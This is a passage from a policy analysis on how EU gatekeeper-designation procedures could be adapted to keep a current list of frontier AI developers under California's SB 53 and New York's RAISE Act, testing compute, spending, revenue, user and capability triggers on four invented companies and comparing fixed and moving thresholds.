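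A definition is clear enough for companies far from the thresholds, but it can leave a company close to them less certain than a designation would. Neither state's law specifies whether compute spent on failed training runs or on generating artificial training data counts toward the thresholds. New York's office can make rules to implement its Act, but SB 53 gives no agency a similar power over California's definitions. The two states could therefore interpret the same words differently, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law might then cover a model in one state but not in another.

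The state laws leave less room for dispute than the Digital Markets Act (DMA). A developer above the thresholds cannot rebut its coverage by arguing that its models are harmless, and the state cannot add a developer below them after an investigation. Any dispute would mostly be over the calculation of whether a developer exceeds the thresholds, and it may take a long time to surface. In California, a court might first consider whether a developer is covered when the Attorney General sues it for a penalty. In New York, the question could come up earlier, at the hearing before the office imposes its daily fine.

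The greatest weakness of a definition is that a company can decide it isn't covered without telling anyone. Suppose a developer leaves failed runs out of its total, arrives at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and publishes nothing. In California, people outside the company might never learn that it was close, because outside estimates are too rough to settle such a case. In New York, people could at least see that the company was missing from the list. But while EU regulators can demand user numbers under the DSA, the RAISE Act does not expressly let the office demand training records from a company that has not filed. The office also cannot put the company on the list using the facts available, as the Commission can under the DMA.

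An employee might reveal the true total. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents when they report their employer with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. But this protection binds only frontier developers, so an employee who misjudges the total at a company below the threshold has to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

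## Which parts of the EU procedure would keep a developer list current?

A law that lists firms needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings a firm under the law, and a procedure for noticing that fact, checking it and acting on it. A regulator can copy either without the other. The EU's threshold of 45 million users would be a poor way to find frontier developers, but most of the procedure would work with a different threshold. *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) reviews the first 34 decisions under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and describes the DMA's rebuttals, qualitative designations and reviews as ways of correcting errors.

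Bostoen and Monti also expected the gatekeeper list to stay much the same for years, and so far it has. The group of leading AI developers is less stable. By the measure used later in this section, the number of developers within a year of the leader doubled from five to ten between August 2024 and August 2025.

### Five triggers tested on four developers

Four invented companies show what different triggers would find:

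- Parlance runs a chatbot with 120 million monthly users in the EU. It earns $6 billion a year, spends $5 billion on AI research and trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- Cloister trained an equally large model but sells nothing. Investors cover its research budget of $3 billion a year, and its staff use the model to design the next one.
- Openfield publishes its models' weights, or parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. It trained its best model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $600 million on research.
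- Graft downloaded Openfield's model and trained it further with 5 × 10^24 operations. It has few customers and spends only $30 million a year, but its training method works so well that its model is nearly as capable as Parlance's.

The thresholds come from existing laws and proposals. The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses 45 million monthly EU users. California's SB 53 uses revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year and training compute above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest research spending above $1 billion last year or planned for this one. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the frontier by a test score no more than a year behind the best. No authority has ruled on cases like these, so the results in the table are inferences from the rules.

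| Trigger | Parlance | Cloister | Openfield | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Caught after release, once its average reaches 45 million. Parlance holds the count | Missed, with no outside users to count | Missed. It can count visitors to its own website, but nobody has a total for the copies | Missed. Graft holds the count |
| Revenue | Caught in the January after its first year above $500 million. The figure is in its accounts | Missed. Its accounts show no sales | Missed. The figure is in its accounts | Missed. The figure is in its accounts |
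| Training compute | Caught when training starts. Parlance and the owner of the chips hold the figure | Caught when training starts. Cloister and the owner of the chips hold the figure | Caught when training starts. Openfield and the owner of the chips hold the figure | Missed. Graft knows its own compute, and Openfield knows the original model's |
| Research spending | Caught when it plans to spend over $1 billion in a year. The figure is in its budget | Caught when it plans to spend over $1 billion in a year. The figure is in its budget | Missed by $400 million. The figure is in its accounts | Missed. The figure is in its accounts |
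| Measured capability | Caught at release at the latest. Anyone can test the chatbot | Caught only if Cloister reports its own results or lets a regulator run tests | Caught at release at the latest. Anyone with enough chips can test a copy | Caught at release, if somebody thinks of testing it |

User numbers and revenue identify only the company that is already well known. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. That would presumably include people running their own copies of Openfield's model, but Openfield cannot count them. The report proposes reach as a way to find models whose biases matter because many people use them, whether or not the models are at the frontier. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, using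 reach could bring more providers under the law, and regulators would have to learn to monitor effects such as misinformation. A user threshold therefore seems better suited to a separate list, like the DSA's, than to a list of frontier developers.

A spending test can identify Cloister before it has trained anything, but whether it covers Openfield depends on how the law adds up the money. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, uses three-year totals. Openfield would have spent $1.8 billion and earned $120 million in that time, so it would qualify as a large developer under the bill, but not under Ball and Ramakrishnan's version of the test.

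Graft is the hardest to catch. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold counts inference, the computing that a model does when it answers questions. It lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or let it compute for longer on each answer, which needs no additional training.

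A regulator could count the compute that Graft inherited. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting "teacher" models, whose outputs a developer uses to train another model, but leaving out open resources. If Graft had trained its model on answers from Parlance's chatbot, Parlance's compute would count, although only Parlance knows the figure. Openfield's model would presumably be an open resource, so Graft's total would stay at 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. The exclusion makes sense, because without it any student who adjusted Openfield's model on a laptop would count as a frontier developer. But it also means that no reasonable way of counting compute will identify Graft.

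Measured capability is the only trigger that can identify all four companies, but there is little to test until training is well under way, and testing Cloister depends on its cooperation. A list would therefore need at least two triggers. Compute or spending would identify developers before training, and measured capability would identify those the first trigger missed. This is an inference from four invented cases, though o1-mini is a real example of a capable model that a compute threshold would probably miss.

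A developer can be put on a list of firms because of a single model it trained. As an intermediate step towards regulating the firm, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying firm-wide duties to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. Suppose Cloister's model discovers a method for training an equally capable successor with half the usual compute, and later a third model with a tenth. The third model would be below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count it anyway because a covered model helped to design it. Nobody would have to answer that question if Cloister were already on the list, because its duties would apply to the whole firm.

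### Why a user line can stand still

The DSA's threshold can stay at 45 million users because it represents a tenth of the EU's population, which doesn't depend on technology. The population also limits how many EU users a service can have. AI capability has no such limit, and a developer is at the frontier only in comparison with others. The AI Act uses both relative and fixed measures. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but its compute threshold is a fixed number.

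*Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, today's largest model would have used a tenth as much compute as the largest model about a year and a half from now. The paper recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations to cover fewer models from earlier generations.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. A regulator that wanted to catch every model at that level would have to keep lowering the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls this impractical, because a low threshold would also catch many old and ordinary models. It recommends using compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise.

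### A fixed line and a moving line

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

In August 2023, GPT-4 had the best score, 126.2. Suppose a regulator introduced a list in August 2024 that covered every developer whose best model had reached that score, meaning those no more than a year behind the leader. The regulator could then leave the threshold at 126.2 or keep updating it to the best score of twelve months earlier. The table applies both rules to Epoch AI's scores.

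| End of August | Fixed line | Developers covered | Moving line | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 126.2 | 5 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI) | 126.2 | The same 5 |
| 2025 | 126.2 | 10 (adds Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Moonshot, xAI) | 130.0 | The same 10 |
| 2026 | 126.2 | 14 (adds MiniMax, NVIDIA, Thinking Machines, Z.ai) | 150.0 | 10 (adds Thinking Machines and Z.ai, drops Microsoft and Mistral) |

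Over the two years, the fixed line's list gains nine developers and loses none. By the end it includes NVIDIA, whose best model scored almost 20 points below the leader's. The moving line's list gains six of the same nine and loses Mistral, whose score rose by 15 points while the line rose by almost 24. Microsoft joins the moving line's list and leaves it again during the period. The two lists are identical in August 2025, because the best score had risen by only 4 points in the year to August 2024. They differ once the jump in scores that came with reasoning models raises the moving line.

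The moving line is also less stable. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, would have joined the list in February 2026, left in April, rejoined in June and left again in August, as its releases repeatedly overtook the previous year's records and then fell behind them. Thinking Machines was on the list at the end of August by 0.2 points, although Epoch AI's 90% range for its score is 147.2 to 151.9. The index also has patchy coverage of smaller models, because Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier ones, and a model like Cloister's would never appear.

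A regulator would therefore need tests of its own. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a method for the AI Act. It combines several general tests, such as science questions and programming problems, and weights them using a statistical technique that finds the main pattern in how models' scores differ. The authority picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. They recommend that the method be updated every six months, that a group of experts choose the tests, and that precautions be taken against companies that deliberately underperform. A reference model would work for a fixed line or a moving one, since the authority could keep the same model for years or replace it at every update.

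A moving threshold can also be based on compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a rule under which a regulator would identify the largest existing model and, for the next three months, cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The paper's median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. Under the AI Act's fixed threshold, the median totals imply about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* also suggests a threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Publishing such a threshold would reveal the leader's compute, which would be ten times the published figure. The study's alternative, linking the threshold to the growth trend across several frontier models, would reveal less.

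### Do older models stop being dangerous?

The main objection to a moving line is that a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. If Mistral's 2025 model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could still do so after the line moved past it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* accepts that the choice between the two lines depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier.

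Both kinds of risk exist. New and poorly understood behaviour is likely to appear first in the most capable models, so regulators have a reason to watch the leading developers most closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would remain true even if dangerous capabilities had spread to many smaller developers. Some older risks also shrink as society builds defences, and *Training Compute Thresholds* gives this as a reason to let thresholds rise. But defences may not improve as fast as thresholds rise.

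Regulators could answer this objection by using both lines and covering any developer above either. This would be useful if the lines measured different things and brought different duties. If both used the same general score, every developer above the moving line would also be above the fixed line once the moving line was higher, so the combined list in August 2026 would be the fixed list of 14. Instead, the moving line could measure general ability and bring the full set of duties, while the fixed line could measure one danger, such as practical help with making pathogens, and bring only the duties relevant to it. Mistral would then have lost most of its duties in 2025 but kept the narrower ones if its model failed the pathogen test. This two-part design is an inference from the objection, and regulators would still have to agree on what the test should contain.

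### Reporting before anything exists

The EU can wait to regulate a social network until it has an audience, because the network cannot harm users it does not yet have. An AI developer can cause harm before it has users. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include theft, sabotage, and using an unreleased model to make money on financial markets. Any part of the EU procedure that starts once a service has an audience would therefore have to start earlier for AI.

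Compulsory self-reporting transfers well to AI, because the developer is the first to know what it plans to train. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends three reports on each model. The first would come when the developer has decided how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training. The second would come after training, and the third when the model is in its final form. The first report would include the number and type of chips, how heavily the developer expects to use them, how long training will last and the model's basic design. It would contain little information about risk, since there would be no model to assess, but it would give the regulator time to prepare its tests.

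Belfield suggests a stronger incentive to report than the EU's fines. Companies could buy the latest AI chips only if they took part in the regulatory scheme, which would include notifying the government before a frontier training run. This would work on Cloister, which needs chips, but would have little effect on Graft, which needs very few.

Reporting works less well for a capability trigger. If a high test score brings extra duties, a developer has a reason not to run the test. The law could require every developer above a lower level of compute or spending to run a standard set of tests regularly. But Graft would be below that level too, so the regulator would have to test promising new models itself.

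### Checking the figures

Official estimates would be as useful for AI as for platforms, because there is more than one way to check a developer's training compute figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that developers report two estimates, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's design, which usually agree to within a factor of two. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the simple design-based formula differs from a more detailed calculation by about 6%.

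Suppose that Cloister declares 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. The regulator learns that it ran 50,000 chips for 60 days, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and assumes that they achieved 40% of that speed:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

The estimate is above the threshold and the declaration is below it, but a small change in the assumed 40% would account for the difference. The regulator should ask for Cloister's records before it decides, as with a user count close to the threshold. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 would have been much harder for Cloister to reconcile with its declaration.

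The study suggests that regulators look for undeclared training runs by keeping a database of large computing clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting whistleblowers. It also suggests investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, and this might lead a regulator to Graft. The study warns that the AI Act may not give authorities access to cloud companies' data. But the Act does let the Commission designate a model with systemic risk that it finds without being notified, according to the consolidated text published by the European Commission.

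### Rebuttals, additions and evasions

Developers should be able to rebut a listing, because any threshold will catch some models that pose little risk. The AI Act's rebuttal process suits AI developers better than the DMA's, because a developer that could suspend its duties by raising doubts might finish training before it had to comply. But the AI Act should adopt the DMA's deadline of 45 working days for a decision. A moving threshold would also reduce rebuttals, since models that had fallen far behind newer ones would leave the list automatically.

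The law should also limit the arguments a developer can make in a rebuttal, as the DMA does. A marketplace can reasonably be left off a list because nobody outside the company uses it, but that argument is a bad one for Cloister, since its model could still be stolen. If a developer submits a rebuttal before training a model, the regulator could accept it provisionally and decide again when the model is ready for testing.

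Qualitative designation is indispensable, because a list based on compute could not otherwise include Graft. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a real example. ESM3 generates proteins, and its developer trained it with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because it takes in and produces an unusual kind of data.

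The DMA's version of this procedure would be too slow. Its cloud investigations lasted almost thirteen months, and in that time a model that began level with the leader could fall more than a year behind. One solution would be to list a developer provisionally when official tests showed its model was above the capability line. The most urgent duties would apply immediately, and the listing would lapse unless the regulator confirmed it within, for example, three months. The Commission's power to list emerging gatekeepers early is a partial precedent. The Commission has never used that power, which suggests a deadline for opening a case is as important as the power to open one.

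The DMA's rules against splitting would also work for a developer list, but only in part. Treating a corporate group as one firm would stop Parlance from staying off the list by dividing its research budget among five subsidiaries.

A developer can also split the training instead of the company, by training a model in stages, discarding some versions, reusing parts of others, and counting only the last stage. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that excluding discarded versions and repeated computations from the total would let developers hide much of their work. An anti-splitting rule for AI should therefore cover every stage that contributed to the final model, whichever company in the group carried it out.

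Regulators would also need a consistent rule for what counts as one model, which is hard to achieve. Bostoen and Monti note that under the DMA, the Commission treated Apple's operating systems for phones and tablets as two services but Google's as one. A study published by the Joint Research Centre gives two ways to decide whether a modified AI model is a new one. A regulator can compare how the two versions behave, or use a substitute such as the compute spent on the change. According to the study, it is hard to say how large a change must be to make a model new. It recommends experiments to test whether the substitutes predict changes in behaviour. In Graft's model, for example, a small amount of compute changed behaviour a great deal.

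### Leaving the list

A delayed exit is even more necessary with a moving line than under the DSA, since MiniMax joined the list twice and left it twice in six months. The delay could be shorter than the DSA's full year, however. MiniMax returned less than seven weeks after it first left, so a six-month delay would have kept it on the list without a break. Mistral fell below the line in September 2025, and the DSA's rule would have kept it on the list until at least September 2026.

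A developer's duties should not all end at the same time. A developer that has fallen behind the frontier may no longer need to report on its newest models, but it may still have an old one worth stealing. Its duty to protect that model could last until it deletes or publishes the weights. Openfield publishes its weights at once, so it would have no secret weights left to protect. Taking Openfield off the list later would not delete the copies people had already downloaded, which is a reason to complete its risk assessment before release.

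### How often should the line move?

The DMA's three-year reviews would be far too slow. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest model will use 64 to 125 times as much compute after three years. *Training Compute Thresholds* and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updates every six months. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that any single threshold has problems, and says that lawmakers must be able to change whatever they write into law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls for thresholds that governments can easily update.

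The power to update a threshold does little to keep a list current if regulators don't use it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the AI Act's threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

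The DSA's rule on population is a better model, because it specifies when the Commission is to change the threshold and how to calculate the new one. A law on AI could likewise set a formula, such as a tenth of the compute trend at the frontier, and apply the result every six months unless the regulator gave reasons to depart from it. The threshold would then stay current even if the regulator did nothing. Frequent changes make planning harder for developers, a conflict that Bertuzzi also raises. The law could reduce this uncertainty by holding each training run to the threshold in force on the day it began.

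A formula updates only the threshold, so the regulator would also have to look for developers missing from the list, as the Commission must do at least once a year under the DMA. Twice a year would suit AI better, since the same test results could be used to update the threshold and to find missing developers.

### Time to comply

Compliance periods need the most change. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, training a leading model usually takes two to four months. If a regulator listed Cloister on 1 March, the day it started a three-month run, Cloister would have until 1 July to comply under the DSA's four-month period, or until 1 September under the DMA's six-month period. It would finish training on 1 June and might be using the model to design the next one before either deadline.

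The law could instead give each duty its own starting date. Developers would need to have protection against theft and sabotage in place when training began, and to complete the risk assessment before anyone used the model for real work, even inside the company. Duties that mainly serve the public, such as publishing a safety plan, could wait three or four months without much harm.

A developer new to the frontier could not build strong security in the three or four weeks between its first report and the start of training. A spending trigger would help, because it could put Cloister on the list when Cloister approved its budget, perhaps many months before the run. Graft would get no such warning, since nobody would know it belonged on the list until its model existed.
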